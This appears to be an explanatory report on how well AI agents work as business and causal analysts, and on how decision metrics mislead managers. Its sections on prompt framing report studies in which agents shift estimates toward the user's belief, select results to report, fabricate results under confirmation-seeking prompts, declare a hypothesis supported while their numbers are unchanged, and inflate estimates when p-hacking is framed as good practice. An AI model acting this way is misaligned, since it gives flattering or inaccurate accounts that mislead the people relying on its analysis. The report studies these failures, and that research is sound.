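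In another respect, ACED-REPAIR is easier than finding causes in a business, because the agent can run 15 experiments on demand, each with a fresh batch of comparable units. A retailer can't reset its customers between tests, and many AI analysts have only past records.

### When a person specifies the question

Agents scored much higher when the same researchers told them what to investigate. In ACED-QUERY, the other part of the benchmark, agents answer causal questions about simulated hospitals, schools and other settings. They can request records or run experiments, but have only four turns. Nine of the 17 models, in at least one version of the agent, scored at least 96% on the simpler yes-or-no questions, such as whether one factor affects another. Guessing scored about 50%.

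Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100% on these questions, but almost never repaired a system in ACED-REPAIR. A vendor can therefore quote a high score on causal questions for a product that would be poor at open-ended diagnosis. The gap gives managers a reason to ask an agent whether the new checkout changed the order rate, rather than why revenue fell. However, such a specific question helps only if the manager already suspects the right cause.

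The hardest specified tasks required an action that improved one outcome without harming another, such as increasing a retailer's orders without increasing its returns. Across all models, the success rate on these tasks was between 45% and 55%, depending on how the researchers set up the agent. Some agents also failed after finding adequate evidence for the right answer, which happened in about a third of failed attempts when there was no limit on turns.

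### Fixing the workflow as well

Netflix goes further and sets most of the method in advance. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's oci-agent. A person writes the analysis plan, which names the action, the outcome and the possible confounders. The agent then follows a prepared template that uses established statistical software. It checks whether the people who got the action resemble those who didn't, and a second agent, called the critic, reviews the results. The person remains responsible for the analysis.

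To find out how much the template helps, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same plans with five levels of support, using ten simulated datasets with known true effects. With only the plan and a small sample of the data, the model produced numbers unrelated to the true effects, though this was a weak comparison because it couldn't run code. With the full workflow, it recovered the true effects in nine of the ten datasets. The workflow also beat the versions in which the model wrote its own analysis, including one with instructions to use double machine learning.

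A disguised version of LaLonde's job-training data was harder. The full workflow's median error was 19% with one comparison survey and 52% with the other. With the second survey, the critic approved the estimate in only one trial, and that warning may be more useful to a company than the estimate. In a separate test on 231 simulated datasets, the 192 estimates the critic approved were clearly more accurate than the 39 it rejected.

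Chou and colleagues give an example from Netflix, which wanted to know whether a new type of entertainment made members more likely to keep subscribing. Without the template, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a plausible regression and wrote a polished report. With the template, the same model's estimate was only a quarter as large. The critic had flagged that most members were very unlikely to try the new entertainment, so those who did were a poor match for the rest.

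The smaller figure is probably safer, but nobody knows the true effect. The workflow had also removed members who were very likely or very unlikely to try the new entertainment, so part of the difference may come from measuring the effect on a different group.

The Netflix results show that a fixed workflow can prevent many mistakes in carrying out an analysis. A person chose the confounders, so the results don't show that an agent can. The workflow depends on the plan including sufficient controls. Leaving out controls was the most common error in CausalReasoningBenchmark, and the controls in the Facebook studies were insufficient.

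### Diagnosing software faults

Engineers have tested AI agents on real failures for longer than business analysts have. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* benchmark, released in January 2025, contains 335 failures from three large software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of records. Depending on the case, an agent must identify the faulty component, the time the fault began, the reason for it, or some combination of these. At release, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11.3% of the cases.

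*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,675 attempts by five models from 2025. The models solved between 3.9% and 12.5% of cases. In 71% of the attempts, the agent interpreted the data in a way the values didn't support. In 64% it failed to examine a relevant component or measurement, and in 40% it mistook a symptom for the cause.

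Agents made coding errors in 27% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro made such errors in fewer than 2% of attempts but still misinterpreted the data in 67%. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes the same problem in other cloud systems, where agents sometimes found useful evidence but misread it or gave it too little weight. A manager who checks only that an agent's code runs would miss these failures.

Kim and colleagues also tried to prevent the errors with better instructions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to state a hypothesis for each type of measurement, and in a separate test they warned it about common mistakes. The first instruction led it to examine more of the data, but neither instruction noticeably improved its diagnoses. The researchers blame the design of the agent, because all five models failed in similar ways within it. But they didn't test the models in a completely different design, so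 a weakness common to all five could also explain the failures.

Newer models appear to do better. The benchmark-tracking website LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9% on OpenRCA. If that figure is correct, it is nearly three times the best score in Kim and colleagues' study, although the model still failed about two cases in three. *DataTrace* (2026), a later benchmark, also reports that strong models solve "well under half" of OpenRCA cases.

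An agent can also name the right component for the wrong reason. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenRCA 2.0* that earlier datasets record the cause of each failure but not how it led to the symptoms. An agent can therefore get credit for a lucky answer. According to *DataTrace*, a large share of the correct answers in OpenRCA 2.0 had no chain of evidence linking the cause to the symptoms.

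Some tests are also too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined popular public datasets and found that the faulty service usually showed the strongest symptom, so an agent could find it by picking the largest anomaly. In business, the largest anomaly would often be in a large segment or a metric far from the original problem.

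Average scores may not help a company choose a product either. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, warn that the method with the best overall score may not be the best for a particular system. In Kim and colleagues' results, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, but GPT-5 mini solved more of the telecom cases (15.7% compared with 11.8%).

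### An agent at work in Amazon's supply chain

Amazon has reported much higher accuracy for AI agents in its own business. *RADAR* (Hejazinia, Balali and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains why products go out of stock. Five agents each examine a different subject, such as suppliers or demand, and a sixth combines their findings. The agents use more than 60 data tables, prepared by over 50,000 lines of expert-checked code.

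RADAR identified the expert-verified causes 91% of the time, compared with 64% for an earlier single-agent version and 42% for a simple prompt. The data did not support 3% of RADAR's claims, compared with 11% for the single agent and 42% for the simple prompt. These gains suggest that careful data preparation and specialised instructions help, as they did at Netflix.

The 91% measures agreement with experts, and the paper reports no test in which Amazon removed a supposed cause and checked whether stock recovered. If RADAR gives the same wrong cause as the experts, its answer still counts as correct. The final agent rejects findings that conflict with Amazon's established supply chain principles. This probably removes many errors, but it could also remove a correct explanation that the experts hadn't considered.

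Hejazinia and colleagues also report that RADAR's analyses scored 4.8 out of 5 for quality, while human analyses scored 2.0. But the comparison included only ten human analyses. A language model gave the scores, and experts checked 30% of them. Many of the criteria concerned structure, vocabulary and style, which favors a system with detailed instructions. The reported time saving is easier to believe, with RADAR taking about two hours for an analysis that took people 8 to 40.

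### What no benchmark yet tests

None of these tests combines real company records, an open question about a business metric and a cause confirmed by experiment. ACED-REPAIR has an open question and known causes, but its data are simulated. RADAR uses real records but relies on expert opinion for the answers. Dawoud and Talupula (2025), in *ProRCA*, present root-cause software for business data, but they evaluated it on anomalies they had inserted themselves.

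Simulations also leave out common features of business data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover changes over time or measurement errors. The retailer's data has both, since demand varies with the season and some returns are recorded weeks after the sale. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) explains that OpenRCA doesn't give agents the time a fault began or a period known to be free of faults. This makes OpenRCA more realistic in one way, since business analysts rarely have either.

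Every system in ACED-REPAIR has a fault that the agent can repair, and every OpenRCA case is a real failure, so the scores don't show how often an agent would invent a cause, or report that it had found none, when the data doesn't contain one. This matters in business because a fall in revenue may be ordinary variation, or may come from a competitor's sale that appears nowhere in the company's data. ACED-QUERY does include questions with a false premise, and on average the models answered between 72% and 79% of them correctly. But those questions came from small simulated systems, and nobody has reported a comparable figure for the alarms that reach executives.

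## Why the same data can yield opposite AI conclusions

Several analyses of the same company records can each be reasonable and still disagree, so the explanation a manager receives may depend on which analysis the AI analyst happened to run. Researchers call this room for choice analytic flexibility. Benchmarks, by contrast, usually accept one correct answer per question.

### Eight answers to one question

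The hypothetical retailer's chief executive asks whether the new mobile checkout reduced conversion. The earlier difference-in-differences estimate was −0.4 percentage points, but an AI analyst using the same method must still make several choices.

That estimate compared last week (4.4% with the new checkout, 4.0% elsewhere) with the week before (5.0% and 4.2%), which is the closest in season. Averaging the eight weeks before last week gives a baseline of 4.7% and 4.3%, which is less affected by chance.

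The agent must also decide which days to include. On Thursday, a payment company had an outage in the countries with the new checkout, and conversion there was 3.2% that day. Without Thursday, last week's conversion rate for those countries rises to 4.6%, while the other figures stay the same. The agent should exclude Thursday if the outage would have reduced conversion just as much with the old checkout. But if the old checkout would have switched to another payment company, the lost orders are part of the new checkout's effect, and the agent should include Thursday.

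The estimates also depend on which variables the analysis controls for. A social media campaign in the same countries brought in visitors who rarely buy, and adjusting for marketing channel raises every estimate by 0.1 percentage points. The adjustment makes sense if the campaign had nothing to do with the checkout. But if customers whose payments failed came back later through search ads, the checkout partly caused the mix of channels, and adjusting for it removes some of the checkout's harm from the estimate.

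| Estimated effect on conversion, in percentage points | All days | Without Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the previous week | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Compared with the previous week, adjusted for channel | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Compared with the previous eight weeks | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Compared with the previous eight weeks, adjusted for channel | +0.1 | +0.3 |

An agent could write a sensible defence of any of these eight estimates. Even the estimate of zero depends on whether the model compares absolute or relative changes. Conversion fell by 0.3 percentage points in both groups of countries, but the relative fall was 6.4% with the new checkout and 7.0% without it, which slightly favours the new one.

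The margin of error on a single estimate doesn't cover this variation, because it is calculated for one fixed method. Some of the choices have a factual answer. For example, the retailer's engineers could say whether the old checkout would have survived the outage. Others, such as the length of the comparison period, are matters of judgement.

Human experts also disagree in this way. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

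### Repeating an identical request

The same AI model can also reach different conclusions when it repeats an analysis. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six language models the same task ten times under each combination of settings, 480 attempts in total. The models had to combine files covering 12 years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, and estimate whether that rate varied with the number of appointments.

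The estimated relationship varied in size and even in sign between runs with identical settings. Results could differ even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. Much of the variation arose during data preparation, when the models sorted records differently, treated missing department names differently or left out files. The retailer would face the same problem in counting returning customers, because someone who first orders as a guest and later opens an account could count as one customer or two.

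Most runs still showed no statistically significant relationship, and only a few showed one. The models also wrote their code without seeing any results, so the amount of variation could differ for an agent that checks its work as it goes.

An AI model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management research was true. In the 2025 round, its answer matched the published finding all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and was wrong all ten times for 13.9%. Looking for inconsistent answers would therefore have revealed only about half of the hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong at least once.

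ChatGPT also tended to call statements true. When the published research had not supported a hypothesis, ChatGPT was right only 16.4% of the time. It had no data to analyse, so the study provides little direct evidence about AI analysts, but the result is a reason for caution about questions that suggest their own answer.

### Telling an agent to find support

Bertran and colleagues tested how much the wording of a request changes an agent's conclusion. They used three datasets: the red cards, American election surveys, and a randomised experiment on whether AI tools affect how long programming tasks take. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The researchers used four language models and five framings, and a separate AI auditor checked the work:

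| Framing | Instruction to the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | Carry out a rigorous analysis | 23% |
| Positive | Assume the hypothesis is true, but keep to sound practice | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, but maximise the support by any means | 57% |

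Of the 4,946 runs, 67% passed. The auditor rejected work with invented results, the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty, for example.

For the election surveys, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the strongly confirmation-seeking framing than with the sceptical one. For the programming experiment, it was 66 points higher. Random assignment evidently doesn't remove analytic flexibility, because someone still has to choose how to analyse the results.

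Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. The large shifts came from telling agents to search for support.

The audit narrowed the differences but didn't eliminate them. It may have been more thorough than most companies' checks, because the auditor could read everything the agent had done, while a manager usually sees only the final report. But the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models tested, so it may have missed mistakes it tends to make.

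Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study. The agents could depart from it where they saw good reason, but their estimates stayed close to the team's. A detailed method can therefore make results more consistent, but if the method is wrong, the results will share its errors.

### Giving an agent only a belief

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents opposing beliefs could be enough to produce opposing results. The agents studied how immigration relates to support for welfare, coffee to health, social media to teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria to body weight. For each of these four questions, 20 agents received one belief and 20 the opposing one, for a total of 160 analyses. The prompts told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular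 result.

Agents with an anti-immigration belief tended to report that immigration reduces support for welfare, while those with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that it increases support. Their average estimates of the effect of a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by 2.0 percentage points. The gap between human researchers with opposing views had been 2.8 points.

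The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still reached opposing results, with a gap of 0.8 points that came entirely from their own choices.

Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, with its earlier results in view, and at the end it reported one of the 100. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap widened as the agents decided what to try next. For example, two agents found almost the same small negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as evidence. The agent with the pro-immigration belief suspected that other differences between countries were responsible and proposed to adjust for them. The adjustment was sensible,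 but the agent proposed it in response to a result that contradicted its assigned belief.

The gap widened further when agents chose which final result to report. On all four questions, the result an agent reported was closer to its assigned belief than the average result from its tenth round.

The retailer's table shows how the two stages add up. An agent that expects the checkout to be harmful tries only the four analyses that use the previous week, which average −0.25, and reports −0.4. An agent that expects it to be harmless tries only the four that use the previous eight weeks, which average +0.15, and reports +0.3. The reports differ by 0.7 points, of which 0.4 comes from what the agents explored and 0.3 from what they selected.

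An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%) after another agent had tried to repair any errors. Three human experts also reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, and 31 of these passed with a majority. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99, so they could not detect selective reporting.

Passing review meant only that a competent researcher could defend the analysis, and the human experts often disagreed about that. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 immigration analyses that passed, including some from agents with no assigned belief, and 71% gave a negative estimate. An agent that reported a positive effect had therefore picked a minority result. The researchers propose the m-value, a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the defensible ones, to expose such choices.

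### Why the two studies differ on beliefs

The agents' beliefs made only a modest difference in one study but reversed the findings in the other, probably mainly because the amount of searching differed. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models and report one, whereas Bertran and colleagues told only their confirmation-seeking agents to search exhaustively. The nearly identical results in Miao and colleagues' first round fit this explanation, because the agents had beliefs but had not yet reacted to any results.

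The prompts also emphasised the belief to different degrees. Bertran and colleagues stated it once, while Miao and colleagues reminded agents of their perspective at the start of every round and told the immigration agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible.

Another difference is that Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, while Miao and colleagues let agents choose among several measures of immigration and welfare support. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gap remained when Miao and colleagues also fixed the quantity. The studies also used different models, and one counted verdicts while the other averaged estimates. Neither study varied only the amount of searching, so that explanation remains untested.

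### When the wording changes but the numbers don't

A prompt can change an agent's conclusion without changing its calculations. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports 20 runs each of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on the same immigration question. When a prompt told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its reports that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. At the retailer, a similar report could name the checkout as the cause in its summary while its table showed an effect near zero. A chief executive who read only the summary would miss the contradiction.

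Asking for criticism can also distort a conclusion. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model finished statistical results and asked what they meant. The model never misjudged a genuine effect when the request was neutral, but when asked for brutal criticism, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses, for example by objecting to the sample size. A chief executive who asks an AI analyst to harshly criticize a sound experiment may therefore get persuasive reasons to ignore its results.

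The opposite request had a less obvious effect. Balani and Panda asked the model to look hard for positive signs in a study too small to settle its question. Another language model scored all 30 responses as wrong. Most did not claim a positive effect but were too confident that there was none.

The model's conclusion about a confounded result stayed the same in all 120 responses, regardless of the request. This is encouraging, but the results it received already showed that the finding had failed a check, whereas the retailer's order records contain no such warning about weakening demand.

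There is also evidence that agents can resist pressure. Balani and Panda describe a 2026 study by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents reanalysed four published datasets that had shown little or no effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable even when the researchers asked outright for significant results, a request the agents refused as scientific misconduct. But when the researchers presented the search for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many models and produced inflated estimates. A manager's request may be more likely to distort results if it sounds like good practice.

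### What this could mean for a chief executive's request

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) provides the closest evidence to a business setting. Allen and Peterson simulated the prices of 50 hospitals, some of which had merged, so they knew the true effect of the mergers. They also relabelled the hospitals as stores and the prices as revenue to make a retail version. Fourteen language models analysed the data and gave 2,160 responses. One request was a question about whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The others began "I want to show that" and went on to say either that prices rise or that they don't.

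The more accurate models generally raised their estimates when asked to show a rise and lowered them when asked to show no rise. The reduction was especially strong for the newest models at the time, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The retail version gave similar results overall. The requests contained no new evidence about the mergers that would justify changing the estimates.

Allen and Peterson also conclude that the most accurate models were often the most easily swayed. This conclusion is less certain, because they divided each model's shift by its estimate under the neutral request. In hospital departments where the mergers had no effect, an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero, so dividing by it can make a small shift look large.

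A shift towards the user's view can be justified. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy (a model's excessive agreement with its user), points out that a prompt may contain valid evidence. If the retailer's chief executive suspects the checkout because customers have called about rejected cards, the agent should take those calls into account. She can report the calls without asking for a particular conclusion.

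None of these studies observed managers using AI analysts on their own company's records, so we can only infer that a leader who asks an AI analyst to confirm a suspected cause may receive a confirmation that looks sound. The inference is stronger for long sessions in which the leader repeatedly asks the AI to look again, because these resemble the searches in which beliefs mattered most. It is weaker when the leader only mentions the suspicion in passing in a single question.

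The retailer's chief executive might ask the agent to show that the new checkout drove the fall, and receive the estimate of −0.4. The manager responsible for the checkout might ask it to show that the checkout is harmless, and receive +0.3. Either answer could pass a review, and producing another would take little time or money. In Miao and colleagues' study, an agent's complete run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. If only the chief executive asks, nobody at the company sees the other seven estimates. A neutral question would remove the pressure towards one answer, but the agent would still have to choose among the eight.

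## How decision metrics mislead

No matter which of the eight estimates an AI analyst reports, someone at the retailer still has to choose an action. Companies often use a decision metric to make that choice, but the metric can mislead managers even when the model behind it is accurate, because it may measure something other than what the decision depends on.

### From a probability to a yes or no

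Suppose the retailer has a model that estimates each customer's churn risk, the probability that the customer will stop buying in the next three months. Three customers have risks of 41%, 39% and 12%. Ranking them first, second and third hides how close the first two are. The retailer's software then labels everyone at 40% or above "high risk" and emails them a discount. The customer at 41% gets the discount and the one at 39% doesn't, though the model almost certainly can't distinguish between them. A manager who sees only the finished list can't tell who barely reached the cutoff or how uncertain the estimates were.

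The manager also needs information that was never in the score. The discount is worth sending if

reduction in the probability of leaving × profit from keeping the customer > cost of the discount.

A churn score measures none of these three quantities, but vendors recommend acting on it directly. Optimove's *Understanding Risk of Churn*, a guide to the company's marketing software, says the models use signs such as how often and how recently a customer visited. It lists being able to target customers easily by risk level as a benefit. Pecan, which sells prediction software, advises companies to focus on the customers with the highest churn probability.

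### Predicting departures and preventing them

Suppose the retailer tests the discount in a randomised experiment and finds that it works differently in two groups of 1,000 customers. Each discount costs 5, and keeping a customer earns 200.

| | Leave without the discount | Leave with the discount | Customers saved | Profit from the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 400 (40%) | 390 (39%) | 10 | −3,000 |
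| Medium risk | 150 (15%) | 100 (10%) | 50 | +5,000 |

If the company uses the risk score to choose who gets the discount, it picks the group in which the discount saves 10 customers instead of 50. The model correctly predicted who was likely to leave, but many of the high-risk customers may have already chosen a rival, while more of the medium-risk ones may have still been undecided.

Risk would be a good guide if the discount persuaded the same share of would-be leavers in every group. If it persuaded one in ten, it would save 40 high-risk customers and only 15 medium-risk ones. A churn model can't show whether the share is the same, because it predicts who will leave without estimating how a discount would change that.

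*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two field experiments to compare targeting customers by their risk of leaving with targeting them by their likely response to an offer. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal message, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used the results to model which kinds of customer responded to each offer. She then applied both targeting rules to customers already in the experiments, rather than running two rival campaigns, and estimated that targeting by likely response instead of risk would reduce churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the riskiest customers increased churn.

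An offer that saves customers money can still drive some of them away. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports an experiment in which a phone company encouraged some customers to switch to the cheapest plan for their usage. Over the next three months, 10% of the treatment group left, compared with 6% of the control group, so the company lost about 40 customers it would otherwise have kept for every 1,000 it contacted. The study covered 65,000 South American users, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. Ascarza, who worked on the study, suggests that the message alerted some people to how much they were spending.

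A better score would estimate the effect of the offer and include the money at stake. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by the extra profit expected from contacting them, after the cost of the offer, and reports that this approach produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models in two field experiments. Such a score needs experimental data. In the job-training data, a method that estimated the average effect correctly from observational records still misestimated the effects for different kinds of people.

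Return on advertising spend can mislead managers in a similar way. Suppose the retailer spends 100,000 on a campaign that brings in 400,000 of sales, a return of 4. It raises the budget to 150,000, and sales from the campaign rise to 450,000. The return is now 3, which still looks healthy, but the extra 50,000 of advertising brought in only 50,000 of sales, so the retailer lost money on it after paying for the goods. A director deciding whether to raise or cut the budget needs the return on the next unit of spending, not the average return.

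### Early results as a stand-in for later ones

Executives often can't wait a year to learn whether a change worked, so they judge it by a proxy, an early outcome that stands in for a later one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out when this is valid. Their method combines an experiment that has measured only the proxies with older records that contain both the proxies and the long-term outcome. An analyst uses the older records to calculate

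index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average long-term outcome Y among people with proxy values s and earlier characteristics x. The difference in the average index between the experiment's two groups equals the long-term effect under three conditions:

- Chance decided who got the action, or the analyst has adjusted for every confounder.
- Among people with the same proxy values and earlier characteristics, knowing who got the action gives no further information about the long-term outcome. This is the surrogacy condition.
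- The proxies predict the outcome in the same way in the older records as they would in the experiment.

A company that has only the short experiment and the older records can't test the surrogacy condition, because neither dataset contains both the action and the long-term outcome.

Suppose the retailer wants to raise annual profit per customer and uses orders in the first month as its proxy. In past records, each extra first-month order is associated with 30 more in annual profit. A discount raises first-month orders from 1.0 to 1.2 per customer, so the index predicts a gain of 0.2 × 30 = 6. But an order earns 20 at full price and only 12 with the discount, so first-month profit falls from 20 to 14.40 per customer. Customers also make some purchases earlier than they otherwise would, which removes 0.15 later full-price orders per customer, worth 3 in profit. Annual profit therefore falls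 by 8.60 per customer, even though the proxy rises by 20%. The surrogacy condition fails because the discount also affects profit through lower margins and lost later orders.

A proxy can fail even if the action affects the long-term outcome entirely through it. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), the index overestimates long-term effects when an unrecorded confounder influences both the early and late outcomes. At the retailer, keen customers order more in the first month and the rest of the year, so part of the 30 reflects keenness, which a discount doesn't create. A company may then see short-term engagement rise while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

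Athey and colleagues tested their index on a California job-training experiment that had followed people for nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them using data from three other locations. With six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records, the index came close to the true nine-year effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. However, the researchers could see the true answer when they judged how many quarters were enough. They recommend building a library of proxies that have worked in several studies of the same kind of programme.

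Online companies have more experience with proxies than most. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. At a company that runs 10,000 experiments a year, the remaining 5% would still amount to 500 decisions, and two months is a short time in which to lose a customer's loyalty. Sigerson and colleagues also give examples in which the early result pointed the wrong way:

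| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group | More activity by most measures after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
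| Bing deliberately worsened its search results | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

Most of these changes concern quality, which customers may take months to notice. The participants said reversals are also more common with aggressive charging in games and in some pricing experiments. The retailer should therefore trust a two-week test of a button's colour more than a two-week test of cheaper packaging. Evidence of long-term harm is also limited, because companies tend to stop experiments early when the results look bad.

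Choosing a proxy can matter as much as choosing a model. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of deciding whom to target. Rules that maximised one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the existing practice, but the paper's surrogate index closely matched the effect on actual revenue over 18 months.

### The option that looks best

Companies also use decision metrics to pick a winner from many options. Suppose the retailer tests 20 email subject lines on about 3,000 customers each, and every one has the same true order rate of 5%. The standard error of each measured rate is 0.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking subject line will be too high by an average of

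1.87 × 0.4 ≈ 0.75 percentage points.

The marketing team will expect an order rate of about 5.75%, so if it sends the winning email to a million customers, it will get 7,500 fewer orders than it expects. This overestimate is called the winner's curse. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one tends to be too high because chance is more likely to have raised it. The average error grows with the number of options, from 0.56 standard errors with two to 2.5 with 100, so an AI analyst that easily generates 100 options makes the overestimate larger.

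Usually some options really are better than others. If their true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and each estimate has standard error σ, then

expected true value = average of all options + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − average of all options).

When τ and σ are equal, the company should expect half of the apparent advantage. The top option is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally precise, but its forecast is too high.

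When some options are measured less precisely than others, the ranking itself becomes unreliable. Suppose 20 options are equally good, but ten have standard errors three times as large as the rest. One of those ten will rank first more than nine times in ten. For the same reason, the retailer's smallest countries will tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a league table, and an executive may reward one country manager and replace another because of chance. A new test of only the winner gives an estimate without this bias.

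### Weights in composite scores

A composite score combines several measures into one number, which requires someone to decide how much each measure counts. Suppose the retailer can expand in only one of three countries and scores each from 0 to 100:

| | Growth | Profit margin | Customer satisfaction | Equal weights | Growth counts double | Margin counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60.0 | **67.5** | 55.0 |
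| Country B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 63.3 | 60.0 | **67.5** |
| Country C | 60 | 50 | 90 | **66.7** | 65.0 | 62.5 |

Each country wins under one set of weights, and the sales records can't establish which set is correct. A chief executive who receives only "Country C: 66.7" is accepting someone's view that the three measures matter equally. The ranking also depends on how widely each measure's scores vary. If satisfaction scores in every country lay between 70 and 75, satisfaction would barely affect the ranking, even if its official weight were large.

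Athey and colleagues offer a less arbitrary method when a company can name the outcome it ultimately cares about. In the simplest version, each measure's weight is its coefficient in a regression of that outcome on all the measures. This bases the weights on prediction rather than opinion, but they predict the effect of an action only under the conditions already described. Leaders also can't use them to settle a disagreement about goals, such as how much profit the retailer should give up for growth.

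More elaborate scores are harder to explain. The workshop participants in Sigerson and colleagues' paper found that managers often need to know why a score moved, and that they lose trust in it when nobody can tell them. Most participants therefore preferred simple measures, often the short-term version of the long-term outcome.

### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose the retailer's support staff solve 70% of complaints within a day and close only those they have solved. The share closed within a day is then a good measure of service. When the chief executive sets a target of 90%, staff start closing complaints they haven't solved, and customers who write in again take up more of their time. The share closed rises to 90% while the share solved falls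 to 65%. An AI analyst investigating why customers are leaving would probably rule out support because the share closed had improved.

A metric can become misleading even when nobody cheats. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between engagement after seven days and engagement after 60 days. If the company then sends a notification every seven days, seven-day engagement rises, but its link with 60-day engagement may break, because that link came from people who returned by choice. Software that searches for ways to raise a metric can find the same shortcuts, which is why some of ACED-REPAIR's simulated worlds included a control that improved only the reported figure.

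Managers can also start treating a measure as if it were the goal, which accounting researchers call surrogation. Suppose the retailer's average churn risk score falls from 22% to 18% after the marketing team sends more emails. The emails brought people to the website, and recent visits lower the score, but just as many customers left as before. A manager who announces that retention has improved is confusing the score with retention.

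*Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to use a measure as a substitute for the strategy behind it. The results supported the researchers' prediction that managers do this, and that they do it less when their pay depends on several measures of the same goal. In a later study by the same researchers, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, managers who had helped select the strategy were less prone to surrogation.

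Removing the bonus doesn't stop people from treating a measure as the goal. *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, found that just having a measure was enough to cause this, apparently because thinking about the measure takes less effort than thinking about the goal. The experiments concerned performance measures in general, so applying them to scores from AI software is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a churn score arrives every day as a precise percentage, while customer loyalty is hard to observe.

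### Zillow Offers

Zillow Offers, a business run by the American property website Zillow, used price forecasts to buy homes, then renovated and resold them. In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about 25% of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy.

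Zillow used the model to predict home prices, and its predictions were poor. On the earnings call, Zillow explained that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Chief executive Rich Barton told investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). Even if a model's errors average out over several years, they can still ruin a company that buys thousands of homes in one quarter if that quarter's errors all go the same way.

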